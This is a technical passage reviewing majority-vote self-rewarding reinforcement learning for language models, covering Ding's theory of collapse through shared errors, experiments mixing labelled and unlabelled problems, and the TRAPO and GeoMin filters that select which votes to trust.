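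### How unrelated errors become shared

Ding offers an explanation of how votes can pass from the first kind of error to the second. In the model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on a problem is a logit $z$, which makes the probability of + equal to $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=0$ the model is undecided, and the size of $z$ measures its confidence. With three rollouts per problem, the simplest policy-gradient method and a majority-vote reward, the average update to the logit is

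$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive if the model prefers + and negative if it prefers −, so training on one problem alone strengthens whichever preference the model already has. GRPO only multiplies $F$ by a constant.

The problems influence one another through a shared parameter $v$:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v .$$

Each $u_i$ belongs to one problem, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ moves all of them. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for some number or output format. With learning rate $\eta$, the logits then change on average at the rate

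$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term carries a factor of $1/N$ because a problem in a larger set comes up less often. The second does not, because every problem in every batch trains $v$.

Suppose that half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, with equal confidence. Their pulls on $v$ cancel, and each problem sharpens separately. Random sampling then nudges all the logits slightly towards +. If the problems are still undecided, the nudge strengthens the pull of those leaning towards + and weakens the pull of the others. The average pull becomes positive, so $v$ moves further in the same direction and the nudge grows. This happens whenever the slope of $F$ is positive, which for three rollouts means $|z|<1.317$, or a probability of + between 0.21 and 0.79. Outside this range,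 the nudge shrinks.

Sharpening gradually carries every problem out of the unstable range, so the outcome is a race. In a larger set, each problem sharpens more slowly, which leaves the shared nudge more time to grow. If all problems start with confidence $a$, the nudge grows in total by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,G(a),\qquad G(a)=\ln\frac{F(1.317)}{F(a)} .$$

Ding's simulations collapse once this amplification $\Lambda$ passes a critical value of about 2.6, where a nudge has grown roughly thirteenfold. Solving for $N$ gives the critical number of problems,

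$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,G(a)} .$$

For example, an initial confidence of 0.5 means that the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. Then $F(0.5)=0.0576$, $F(1.317)=0.0962$, and $G(0.5)=\ln(0.0962/0.0576)=0.514$. With a coupling of 0.1,

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{0.01\times0.514}\approx506 .$$

Direct simulation with these settings puts the threshold at about 536.

The theory explains why there should be a threshold, but it does not predict where the threshold lies for a real model. The figure of 506 problems assumes a coupling of 0.1, which was chosen for illustration and which nobody has measured in a language model. A coupling of 0.05 would give about 2,020 problems and one of 0.2 about 126. The figure of 506 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the language-model runs of He and colleagues, which were stable on 128 problems and failed on 512.

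Its other predictions are more useful. In the simulations, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 increased the threshold only from 355 to 765 problems. A model that starts out less confident collapses on fewer problems, and one that starts outside the unstable range on every problem does not collapse, however long it trains.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, since errors might accumulate when problems repeat. In Ding's model, however, a larger supply of problems gives the shared error time to grow. The runs of He and colleagues fit Ding's model better on this point, because the ones that revisited a few problems hundreds of times were the stable ones.

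There is also some evidence that shared answers appear as language models collapse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models by majority vote on 7,500 mathematics problems and counted the different final answers in each batch. The count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave one answer across whole batches. Training remained stable when they blocked the gradient on the final answer's tokens and updated the model only on its reasoning and formatting. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over nine benchmarks reached 43.3, against 41.4 for the best checkpoint of ordinary voting and 43.9 for verified answers. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one, so the change to the gradient may not explain all of the improvement. Still, Ding's theory implies that blocking the easiest route to a common answer should help.

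### A test in a small Transformer

Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. Brief supervised training brought it to between 82% and 92% accuracy. After that, it trained only on its own majority votes.

The ordinary network often collapsed to one answer for every input, with accuracy falling to 50%. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Ding then removed the shared direction, which moves all the answers together. The altered network processes each input twice, the second time with the two halves exchanged, and subtracts one output from the other, so any change that raises both outputs equally cancels. This network never collapsed in 168 runs on sets of up to 2,048 problems. When Ding added back an adjustable shared bias, 335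 of 336 runs at the two strongest settings collapsed. This is good causal evidence that, in this network, collapse to a single answer requires a shared direction.

The theory was much less successful at forecasting individual cases. Ding measured the couplings in each network before reinforcement learning and used them to predict which conditions would mostly collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. However, they ranked the runs by risk fairly well. The theory predicted almost no growth of the shared error in one network, but that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the problem is that the theory treats the couplings as fixed, but they change as the network learns.

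Ding added a bonus for balancing the two answers across the batch, which stopped the network from giving the same answer every time. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often. Checking that answers vary is therefore not enough to detect collapse, since a constant answer is only the most visible kind of shared error. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

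### Are wrong votes harmless or not?

Wang and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they masked the wrong votes, which they call the main cause of collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes hardly change the direction of training. Much of the disagreement comes from how long each group observed training.

Wilson and colleagues' main comparison covers one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for about 20 steps of 256 problems, less than a fifth of one pass through their training set. The vote did not become a worse guide over that period. At step 20, votes delivered 98% of the verified update, and the angle between the voted and verified updates was 14 degrees. But the collapses in other studies mostly came later, sometimes after hundreds of steps. The randomness of the model's outputs also rose sharply after step 15 of the voting run, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that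 phase.

They looked for early signs of accumulation by measuring how fast the sum of the errors grew over nine steps. If the errors at different steps were unrelated, their sum would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of about 0.5. The measured exponent was 0.594, compared with 0.540 for the same errors with randomly assigned signs, so the errors were adding up slightly faster than chance. The verified gradients added up much faster, with an exponent of 0.762.

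If those rates held for a hundred times as many steps, which is a rash assumption, the summed error would grow about 15-fold and the verified signal about 33-fold. The errors would fall further behind the signal, and the model would not collapse. Something must therefore change later in training, and the most likely candidate is the coherence of the errors. Ding's instability would have this effect, since it multiplies a small shared error many times over. It is not yet known whether the small shared component that Wilson and colleagues measured starts such growth.

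On this reading, the two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues masked wrong votes throughout training, which removed the harmless early errors along with any that later became shared. Their result shows that collapse requires wrong votes, but not that every wrong vote contributes to it. Masking wrong votes only early or only late in training would help show which ones do.

The older remedy of using votes from the frozen starting model also fits this explanation. Shafayat and colleagues found that it helps to prevent collapse. The votes stay fixed even if the model drifts towards a common answer. However, they slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that they deliver only 63% of the verified update at step 20, although they are nearly as accurate as current votes.

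Even before any collapse, votes were not a full substitute for verified answers. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues drew 64 answers to each MATH500 problem and took the most frequent one. The accuracy of that answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes, and to 84.5% with training on verified answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by nearly the same amount, 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with verified answers. Training on votes thus made the model give its most frequent answer more reliably, but did much less to improve that answer. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap, which suggests that ordinary noise in the updates was not the cause.

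Coherence also matters less when the goal is to solve the training problems themselves. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model adapting to the problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Its majority votes were almost all wrong from the start, and agreement rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. In a set that small, each problem recurs many times during training, so a wrong vote can reinforce its own answer without help from votes on other problems.

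### What randomly placed labels can do

Neither paper from October studies a mixture of labelled and unlabelled problems. Ding's theory has no labelled problems, and the Transformer experiment uses labels only for the supervised phase before reinforcement learning and for measuring accuracy. The argument below is therefore deduced from the formulas, and neither paper tested it.

Suppose that one labels a random share $f$ of the problems and uses each label only to score its own problem. The error rate drops from $\varepsilon$ to $(1-f)\varepsilon$. The remaining errors are a random sample of the original ones, so their size and coherence stay the same. The floor on misdirection becomes

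$$(1-f)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}} .$$

In the earlier example, labelling 10% of the problems would lower the floor from 0.40 to 0.36, and halving the floor would require labelling half the problems. If labelled problems make up a larger share of the batch than of the pool, $f$ should be their share of the batch. This gives the same labels more effect but repeats the same few problems more often.

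Ding's model leads to a similar conclusion. If labelled problems drop out of the voting, only the unlabelled ones amplify a shared nudge, so the critical number counts only those. With 10% of the problems labelled, the critical number in the example would rise from 506 problems in total to about 562. This estimate ignores the labelled problems' own effect on the shared parameter, which should oppose a nudge if their correct answers are evenly split and the model already gets most of them right.

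Both calculations could overstate the damage over a long run. As a shared error spreads, it also affects the labelled problems, where the labels counteract it as long as some rollouts are still correct. However, Wang and colleagues' runs with randomly chosen labels still collapsed.

Labels can do far more if they expose what the errors have in common. The floor depends on the errors' coherence, $\rho_e$, as well as their rate, so it falls to zero if $\rho_e$ does, even if many votes remain wrong. For example, if a model has begun to answer 0 to unrelated problems, a few labelled examples would reveal the pattern, and the trainer could then withhold the reward for a majority of 0 on every unlabelled problem that looks suspicious. Collecting more votes would not reveal it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* finds that more rollouts make the vote less variable, but if the model's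 most likely answer is wrong, a larger sample still elects it. *ABC-Align* (2026) makes the same point about machine-made labels in general, whose persistent bias does not average out and can be removed only with an outside reference.

The number of labels needed to notice a shared error does not depend much on the size of the pool. If the error affects 5% of the problems, the chance that 60 randomly chosen labels all miss it is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, whether the pool holds 6,000 problems or 600,000. In practice it would take more labels, because recognising a pattern requires several examples, and a rarer error would take more still. But 60 labels cover 1% of the smaller pool and 0.01% of the larger one, so using them only to score their own problems would barely change the floor in either.

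## Is it enough to mix some labelled problems into training?

Mixing some labelled problems into training is usually not enough. The simplest way to use a label budget is plain mixing, in which labelled problems get the verified reward, all other problems get the self-generated one, and nothing filters or corrects the self-generated rewards. Its effect in experiments is modest, as the formulas for randomly placed labels predicted. On the mathematics and logic problems that the models trained for, plain mixing changes a run's best accuracy by at most about three points, and sometimes lowers it. In the one study that also plotted accuracy over training, most of the mixed runs still collapsed. The evidence comes from three papers, two of which share several authors.

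### What the unlabelled problems add

A labels-only control, trained on just the labelled problems, shows whether adding unlabelled ones helps. In *TRAPO*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems and it averaged 39.4 on their mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems gave 39.2 with majority voting as the reward, 39.7 with sentence entropy, and 40.0 with either self-certainty or token entropy. Labelling those 3,000 problems as well gave 43.1. The extra problems therefore added 3.7 points with labels, but at most 0.6 with a self-generated reward.

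Even the 0.6 difference may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only their own filtered method, whose average varied by about ±0.4 over three runs. If plain mixes vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. Outside mathematics, on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, the labels-only model averaged 52.1. Three of the four mixes did worse, including the mix with self-certainty, which averaged 45.6.

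Wang and colleagues found that the unlabelled problems hurt performance. They labelled a random 20% of the problems, about 13 in a batch of 64, and used the vote to reward answers to the other 51. When they trained on the labelled problems alone, the Qwen3 models did consistently better on mathematics. They suggest that too many wrong pseudo-labels can hinder training.

The size of the label budget may explain why the unlabelled problems were nearly useless in one study and harmful in the other. Wang and colleagues request labels throughout training, so a 20% budget over two passes through 17,398 problems comes to nearly 7,000 queries, some for the same problem. Votes can add less to a labels-only run with that much verified data than to one with 1,000 labels.

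A third comparison, from Zhu and colleagues, supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Their full method, GeoMin, reaches 47.9 on Qwen3-8B-Base with 10% of the problems labelled. Without the stage that uses unlabelled problems, it reaches 46.2, which is still 3 points above their best plain mix with the same share of labels (43.2). However, GeoMin's labelled stage also triples the advantages on problems where the model's activations do not yet separate right rollouts from wrong ones. The plain mixes lack this reweighting, which could explain part of the gap.

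### What the labels add

Another test is to keep the pool of problems fixed and compare a run without labels to a run with some. Yang and colleagues did this with 8,000 problems from the DeepMath collection, of which they labelled 2,000. Zhu and colleagues used harder problems from the same collection and labelled 10%. The table gives the average mathematics score without and with labels.

| Reward on unlabelled problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 25% labelled | Qwen3-8B-Base, 10% labelled |
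|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 36.8 → 37.2 | 42.7 → 43.2 |
| Self-certainty | 35.9 → 33.2 | 36.6 → 37.4 |
| Token entropy | 34.7 → 35.8 | 37.2 → 39.2 |
| Sentence entropy | 37.1 → 34.3 | 40.2 → 40.7 |
| Pseudo-labels from a slowly updated teacher model | not tested | 40.9 → 41.6 |
| All problems labelled | 39.9 | 46.7 |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, labelling 10% of the problems helped a little with every reward. It closed between 8% and 21% of the gap to full labelling, roughly in proportion to the number of labels. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, models trained with two of the four rewards scored nearly three points lower with labels than without. Neither paper explains this, and with only single runs, the drop could be due to chance.

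The largest effect in either paper is outside mathematics. With token entropy on Qwen3-8B-Base, labels raised the average on the three general benchmarks from 36.7 to 49.7. Most of the rise came from ARC-c, a multiple-choice science test. But the same model scored only 17.8 on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25, so it must often have failed to give a readable choice. The labels may therefore have improved the form of its answers more than its knowledge.

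Wang and colleagues provide eight more comparisons, all with majority voting and 20% of the labels placed at random. Their logic puzzles are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Task and model | Before training | No labels | 20% labelled at random | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 41.1 |
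| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics, Phi-4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 |
| Logic, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 20.9 |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 90.2 |
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 92.7 |
| Logic, Phi-4-mini | 9.5 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 41.3 |

In mathematics, the labels made almost no difference to three models and lowered the 8B model's score by a point. On the logic puzzles, they helped all three Qwen3 models, but very little compared with full labelling. The gap was most striking for the 8B model, which full labelling raised from 12.4 to 92.7, while training with a fifth of the labels left it slightly worse than before training.

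Across both tables, labels raised the score in 11 of 17 comparisons and lowered it in six, with changes from −2.8 to +3.3 points. The choice of self-generated reward often matters more. Zhu and colleagues also tried plain mixes with 10% labels on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where majority voting reached 47.6 and token entropy only 26.2. The labels therefore did not make up for a bad reward on the other 90% of problems. How much they contributed is unclear from these figures, because Zhu and colleagues did not run the same mixes without labels.

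### Does a labelled anchor break the feedback loop?

Yang and colleagues give a reasonable argument for expecting more from mixing in labelled problems. They point out that the verified reward does not depend on the model's consensus, and argue that labelled examples therefore distinguish correctness from consistency and prevent the model from reinforcing consistent errors. This is true of the labelled problems, but it extends to unlabelled ones only if what the model learns from the labelled problems changes its answers to those too.

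Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect transfer. They assume that the gradients of correct responses to similar problems point partly in the same direction, that the gradients of incorrect responses do too, and that the gradients of correct responses are at right angles to those of incorrect ones. Under these assumptions, a verified update on one problem makes correct responses to similar problems more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

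However, the same assumptions apply to wrong votes. A wrong vote lowers the probability of correct responses to its own problem and, by the same reasoning, to similar problems. The theory thus describes how both errors and corrections spread, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

As a rough calculation, suppose that one wrong habit, such as answering 0, competes with the correct answer on every problem and takes a share $q$ of the rollouts. With GRPO advantages, the average push on the log-odds of the habit has size $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The push is upward if the reward favours the habit and downward if it favours the correct answer, but its size is the same whether the reward comes from a label or a vote.

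Let labelled problems make up a share $f$ of the batch, and let the habit win the vote on a share $m$ of the unlabelled problems. If the habit takes $q$ of the rollouts where it wins and $1-q$ where it loses, every problem pushes equally hard, and the net push towards the habit is proportional to

$$(1-f)\,m-(1-f)(1-m)-f=2(1-f)\,m-1 .$$

This is positive when $m>\dfrac{1}{2(1-f)}$. Without labels, the habit grows once it wins the vote on more than half the problems. Labelling 10% of the batch raises that threshold to 56%, and labelling 20% raises it to 63%. The threshold reaches 100% when half the batch is labelled, so the habit can no longer grow.

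The calculation tends to overstate how much the labels help, because it assumes that a correction on one problem weakens the habit on all of them and that some rollouts remain correct. It also counts only votes for the shared habit, so a model can be wrong on most problems in unrelated ways without crossing the threshold. Still, it suggests that a small share of labelled problems makes collapse harder to start but cannot stop it once it is well under way.

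The experiments of Wang and colleagues are the most direct test, and they contradict the strong form of the claim. Most of their mixed runs collapsed despite having 20% of the labels. The runs also collapsed in a separate experiment where the problems to label were chosen at random from those on which the vote was wrong, so that every label corrected a reward. Like masking the wrong votes, this is only a diagnosis, but it shows that the failure was not simply due to labels going to problems where the vote was already right.

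A model can also earn the full hybrid reward without solving every problem, if it answers the labelled problems correctly and gives a consistent wrong answer to each of the others. With a small fixed set of labels, it may approach this outcome by memorising the labelled answers. Memorisation is a less likely cause in the runs of Wang and colleagues, which made only two passes through the mathematics problems and three through the logic puzzles.

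Ding gives some further reason to doubt that transfer will protect the unlabelled problems. In the neural-network version of the theory, learning on one problem can carry over to related problems and counteract the shared drift. But in Ding's small Transformer, this protection eroded as training changed the network's features. Those runs had no labelled problems, so it remains unknown whether labels would have preserved it.

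Making the vote a smaller part of the reward can limit the damage. *DecomposeRL* scores each response to a claim on seven components, four of which need no label. On unlabelled claims, it drops two of the other three and computes the last by majority vote. A wrong vote then distorts only part of the reward, but the labelled claims still don't correct the vote.

### A higher peak or a prevented collapse

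Labels could help by raising a run's best score or by preventing the fall that comes later. If two runs peak at 40 and one stays there while the other falls to 10, a table of best checkpoints shows the same score for both. Plain mixing might therefore stabilise training in a way that most published scores would not show.

Yang and colleagues measured each run's peak, using a validation set to choose the best checkpoint, including for the plain mixes. Zhu and colleagues trained for 400 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 for validation, so their scores probably also describe the peak. Wang and colleagues also aim for the best checkpoint, but they plot accuracy throughout training as well. Therefore, only Wang and colleagues' curves support the claim that plain mixing fails to prevent late collapse, while all three papers support the claim that it barely raises the peak.

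*M-GRPO* (2025) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. This label-free method stabilises training with a slowly moving copy of the model, and the paper compares it with Self-Rewarded Training at both the best and the final checkpoint. At the end of training, M-GRPO was ahead on all six reasoning benchmarks. Against the best checkpoint of Self-Rewarded Training, it was still competitive and often ahead, but not on every benchmark, so much of its final advantage came from not collapsing.

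Reporting the best checkpoint's score also understates how many labels the method needs. Finding that checkpoint takes a validation set with reference answers, which are not among the 1,000 labels in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. A team with no labels to spare for validation would not know when to stop training, so for that team the final score matters more than the peak.

### Would a larger share of labelled problems help?

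The balance calculation suggests giving labelled problems a larger share of the batch, or more weight in the loss, without adding new labels. None of these studies changes only the batch share or only the weight. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who kept the same 1,000 labelled problems and varied how many unlabelled ones they added. They used a random part of the 3,000 unlabelled problems in the voting runs and a smaller pool in the token-entropy runs.

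| Unlabelled problems | Labelled share | Majority vote | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 300 | 77% | 39.8 | |
| 750 | 57% | | 40.4 |
| 900 | 53% | 39.7 | |
| 1,500 | 40% | 37.9 | 38.6 |
| 2,100 | 32% | 38.4 | |
| 2,250 | 31% | | 38.9 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 39.2 | 40.0 |

In both columns, the scores are slightly above the labels-only result while labelled problems are in the majority, drop below it at 1,500 unlabelled problems, and then partly recover. The initial gain and the drop fit the idea that labels should make up at least half the batch, but the recovery does not, and most of the differences are small enough to be noise. The amount of unlabelled data also changes along with the labelled share, and the scores come only from the best checkpoint, so these runs are weak evidence about collapse.

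A cleaner test would keep the same 4,000 problems, vary only the number of labelled ones in each batch, and follow accuracy well past its peak. With a small labelled set, raising that number could help only up to a point, because once every rollout for a labelled problem is correct, all its advantages are zero and giving it more weight has no effect.

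## How can a small labelled set decide which self-generated rewards to trust?

A filter uses the labelled problems to learn what a reliable vote looks like, then keeps only the unlabelled problems with similar votes. Two such filters, TRAPO and GeoMin, have mostly beaten plain mixing in published tests, by up to about five points, though it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the filtering.

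A perfect filter would have the same effect as Wang and colleagues' masking of wrong votes, which kept training stable. It could protect training from wrong votes but could not replace them with right ones.

Real filters admit some wrong votes and reject some right ones. Precision is the share of admitted votes that are right, and recall is the share of right votes that the filter admits. A filter that admits very few votes can have high precision and still be of little use.

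### Comparing learning curves

TRAPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, judges a vote by how agreement on the problem has changed during training. In every epoch (one pass through the data), the model answers each problem eight times. For a labelled problem, the pass rate $P$ is the share of rollouts that match the reference answer. For an unlabelled problem, TRAPO uses the share that match the current majority answer, which Yang and colleagues call a pseudo pass rate. The rates up to epoch $t$ form the problem's trajectory:

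$$T_q=\bigl(P_q^{(1)},P_q^{(2)},\dots,P_q^{(t)}\bigr).$$

During a warm-up of several epochs, only labelled problems update the model, while TRAPO records trajectories for all of them. It then averages the trajectories in a trusted set, which at first contains only the labelled problems, and compares each unlabelled trajectory $T_u$ with this average $\bar T$ by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{TCS}(u)=\frac{T_u\cdot\bar T}{\lVert T_u\rVert\,\lVert\bar T\rVert}.$$

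An unlabelled problem enters training if its similarity is in the top fraction $p$ of the pool or is at least $\Gamma$. Yang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.1, and they give both 0.4 and 0.5 as the value of $\Gamma$ for their main run. With $M(u)=1$ for an admitted problem and 0 for any other, the training objective is

$$\mathcal J=\mathcal J_{\text{labelled}}+\sum_u M(u)\,\mathcal J_u ,$$

where each $\mathcal J$ is the usual GRPO objective. The trajectories of admitted problems join the trusted set, and the selection repeats in the next epoch.

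The reasoning behind this is that a problem the model is really learning should improve in step with the verified ones. But cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, and lists of positive numbers all point in broadly similar directions. Suppose the trusted average rises through 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while on some unlabelled problem the model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its rollouts throughout. The similarity is

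$$\frac{0.9\,(0.3+0.4+0.5+0.6)}{\sqrt{4\times0.9^2}\;\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2+0.5^2+0.6^2}}=\frac{1.62}{1.8\times0.927}\approx0.97 .$$

If a wrong answer's share of the vote grew from 0.3 to 0.6 at the same pace, it would score exactly 1. Training on votes tends to produce this kind of growth whether the answer is right or wrong. The pseudo pass rate also follows whichever answer currently leads, so the trajectory does not show whether the majority answer has changed.

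In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would exclude nothing. With eight rollouts and readable answers, the majority answer gets at least one of the eight votes, so a pseudo pass rate lies between 0.125 and 1. The least similar trajectory possible starts at 1, then stays at 0.125, and still scores 0.51. If the trusted average rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.6 over eight epochs instead of four, the minimum score is 0.52. A trusted average that started near zero would allow lower scores, but mainly for trajectories that peak early and then fall.

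The published results do not fit this arithmetic. If a threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly every problem, the top fraction $p$ would hardly matter, because a problem needs to meet only one of the two conditions. Yet when Yang and colleagues raised $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the average mathematics score fell from 42.6 to 38.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 should also have made little difference, but the score fell to 39.4, close to the 39.2 of plain mixing. Either the real trusted average was much steeper than in the example, or the code used in the tests measures similarity differently from the printed formula.

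Yang and colleagues also report two different results for the top 10% of problems. They report 39.8 for a threshold of 1.0, which leaves only the top 10%, but elsewhere they report 40.7 for the top 10% and 39.8 for a random 10%. The two 39.8 results match to the decimal on all six mathematics benchmarks, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

Still, trajectories seem to carry some information about reliability. When Yang and colleagues ranked unlabelled problems by similarity to the labelled ones, the model did over 40% better on the top tenth than on the bottom tenth. This ranking used true pass rates, so it partly compared accuracy with itself. However, they report that the relation stayed strongly positive when they used pseudo pass rates instead.

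Averaging the labelled trajectories also matters. When Yang and colleagues instead admitted problems whose trajectories resembled any single labelled trajectory, the score dropped to 39.4, the same as training on the labelled problems alone. They argue that a labelled set contains easy, medium and hard problems, so almost any trajectory will resemble one in the set.

### What the generalisation bound assumes

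Yang and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the model's expected error $R_u$ on unlabelled problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_u\le\hat R_l+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[1-\mathrm{TCS}\bigr]+L_y\left(1-\bar C+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2G}}\right)+\lambda' .$$

Here $\hat R_l$ is the measured error on $m$ labelled problems, $\bar C$ is the average vote share of the majority answer on $n$ unlabelled problems, and $G$ is the number of rollouts per problem. The constant $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ and $L_y$ are scaling constants, and $\lambda'$ covers differences between the labelled and unlabelled sets that training cannot remove. The bound gets tighter as trajectories become more alike and votes become more unanimous.

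The trajectory term depends on an invalid step. Yang and colleagues first argue that if two problems have similar gradients throughout training, their pass rates develop similarly. The bound requires the converse, that similar pass-rate trajectories imply similar gradients. They derive this "by contrapositive", but the contrapositive of their first claim is only that dissimilar trajectories imply dissimilar gradients. The confidently wrong problem in the example shows why the converse can fail.

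The confidence term has a similar problem. The proof treats the majority answer's vote share as an estimate of the probability that the model answers correctly, but the vote share estimates the probability that the model gives the majority answer. The two are the same only if the majority answer is correct, so the bound assumes what the filter is supposed to determine. A model that answers 0 to every problem has $\bar C=1$, so its confidence term is as small as possible even when 0 is wrong.

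Even if both steps held, the bound would guarantee very little in practice, so the case for TRAPO has to rest on its experiments. With eight rollouts, 3,000 unlabelled problems and 95% confidence, the second square root is 0.855. If error runs from 0 to 1 and $L_y=1$, the bound cannot guarantee an error rate below about 85%. The corresponding term for 1,000 labels is about 0.05, so adding labels would hardly tighten the bound.

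### Comparing hidden states

Zhu and colleagues look for signs of a right answer in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Their method, GeoMin, takes the hidden state of a rollout's last token, which can reflect the whole response, and rescales it to length 1 so that only its direction $z$ remains. Averaging over all the tokens instead lowered the mathematics score from 47.9 to 44.5.

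Labels reveal which rollouts on the labelled problems are correct. At each layer, GeoMin keeps one running average of the directions for correct rollouts, $\bar z_1$, and another for incorrect ones, $\bar z_0$. It models each group as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere:

$$f(z)=C_d(\kappa_c)\,e^{\kappa_c\,\mu_c\cdot z},\qquad \mu_c=\frac{\bar z_c}{\lVert\bar z_c\rVert},\qquad \kappa_c=\frac{\lVert\bar z_c\rVert\,(d-\lVert\bar z_c\rVert^2)}{1-\lVert\bar z_c\rVert^2}.$$

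$\mu_c$ is the group's mean direction, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $C_d$ makes the density integrate to 1. The concentration $\kappa_c$ is larger when the directions cluster more tightly. In 4,096 dimensions, the concentration is about 2,730 when the average of the directions has length 0.5, and about 19,400 when it has length 0.9.

The affinity of a new rollout for group $c$ is the logarithm of an average over directions $z_c$ drawn from that group's distribution:

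$$\rho(z,c)=\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{z\cdot z_c}\bigr]=\log C_d(\kappa_c)-\log C_d\bigl(\lVert\kappa_c\mu_c+z\rVert\bigr).$$

In thousands of dimensions, the product $z\cdot z_c$ barely varies around its mean, so the affinity is very nearly $z\cdot\bar z_c$. The difference between the two affinities is then about $z\cdot(\bar z_1-\bar z_0)$, which makes GeoMin's test close to a linear classifier. When Zhu and colleagues used plain cosine similarity to the two mean directions instead, the mathematics score fell by 2.3 points. This drop is surprisingly large, because under this approximation the cosine version differs mainly in ignoring how tightly each group clusters.

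GeoMin uses only the 10% of layers that best separate correct from incorrect labelled rollouts. For an unlabelled problem $i$ with $G$ rollouts, it adds up the differences in affinity over the set $I$ of these layers:

$$s_i=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\sigma_k\sum_{l\in I}\Bigl(\rho\bigl(z_k^{(l)},1\bigr)-\rho\bigl(z_k^{(l)},0\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ if rollout $k$ gives the majority answer and $-1$ otherwise. The score is high when the majority rollouts resemble correct work and the others resemble incorrect work.

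Suppose five rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15. If the summed difference is $+0.2$ for each "12" and $-0.1$ for each "15", the confidence score is $(5\times0.2+3\times0.1)/8\approx0.16$. If the signs are reversed, the score is $-0.16$, although the vote is still five to three. If the model's hidden states differ between right and wrong work, this kind of filter can therefore reject a confidently wrong majority, which trajectory matching has trouble doing.

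GeoMin chooses the cut-off by fitting a Gaussian mixture model with two bell curves to the scores of the unlabelled problems in the batch. The model gives each score a probability of belonging to the curve with the higher centre, and GeoMin admits problems for which that probability exceeds 0.5. If the curves have equal weights and centres at $-0.1$ and $+0.15$, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.025. If 80% of the scores belong to the lower curve, the cut-off rises to about 0.039. Zhu and colleagues varied the required probability between 0.4 and 0.7 with little effect on the results.

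None of this works on an untrained base model, because the hidden states of its correct and incorrect rollouts are mixed together. GeoMin therefore trains on labelled problems alone for its first 100 steps, then uses the filter for another 300. Zhu and colleagues note that a model whose hidden states are less separated at the start would need a longer first stage.

### Selectors compared at equal budgets

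A filter changes both the number and the quality of the unlabelled problems, so a fair test compares it with other ways of choosing the same number. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems. When each selector admitted 30% of the unlabelled problems, the average mathematics scores were as follows.

| Selector | Uses the labels to select? | Average score |
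|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 39.7 |
| Lowest sentence entropy | No | 40.2 |
| Highest self-certainty | No | 40.5 |
| TRAPO | Yes | 41.8 |

Training on the labelled problems alone gave 39.4, so a random 30% added almost nothing. Choosing confident problems added a little more, and TRAPO added 1.3 points over the better of the two confidence measures. That margin is larger than the variation of about ±0.4 between repeated TRAPO runs and is the best estimate here of what the labels contribute to the selection. On the three general benchmarks, TRAPO averaged 55.5, while the other selectors scored between 53.0 and 53.6.

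Yang and colleagues also varied the share of problems admitted.

| Share admitted | Random | TRAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 30% | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| 50% | 37.9 | 40.1 |
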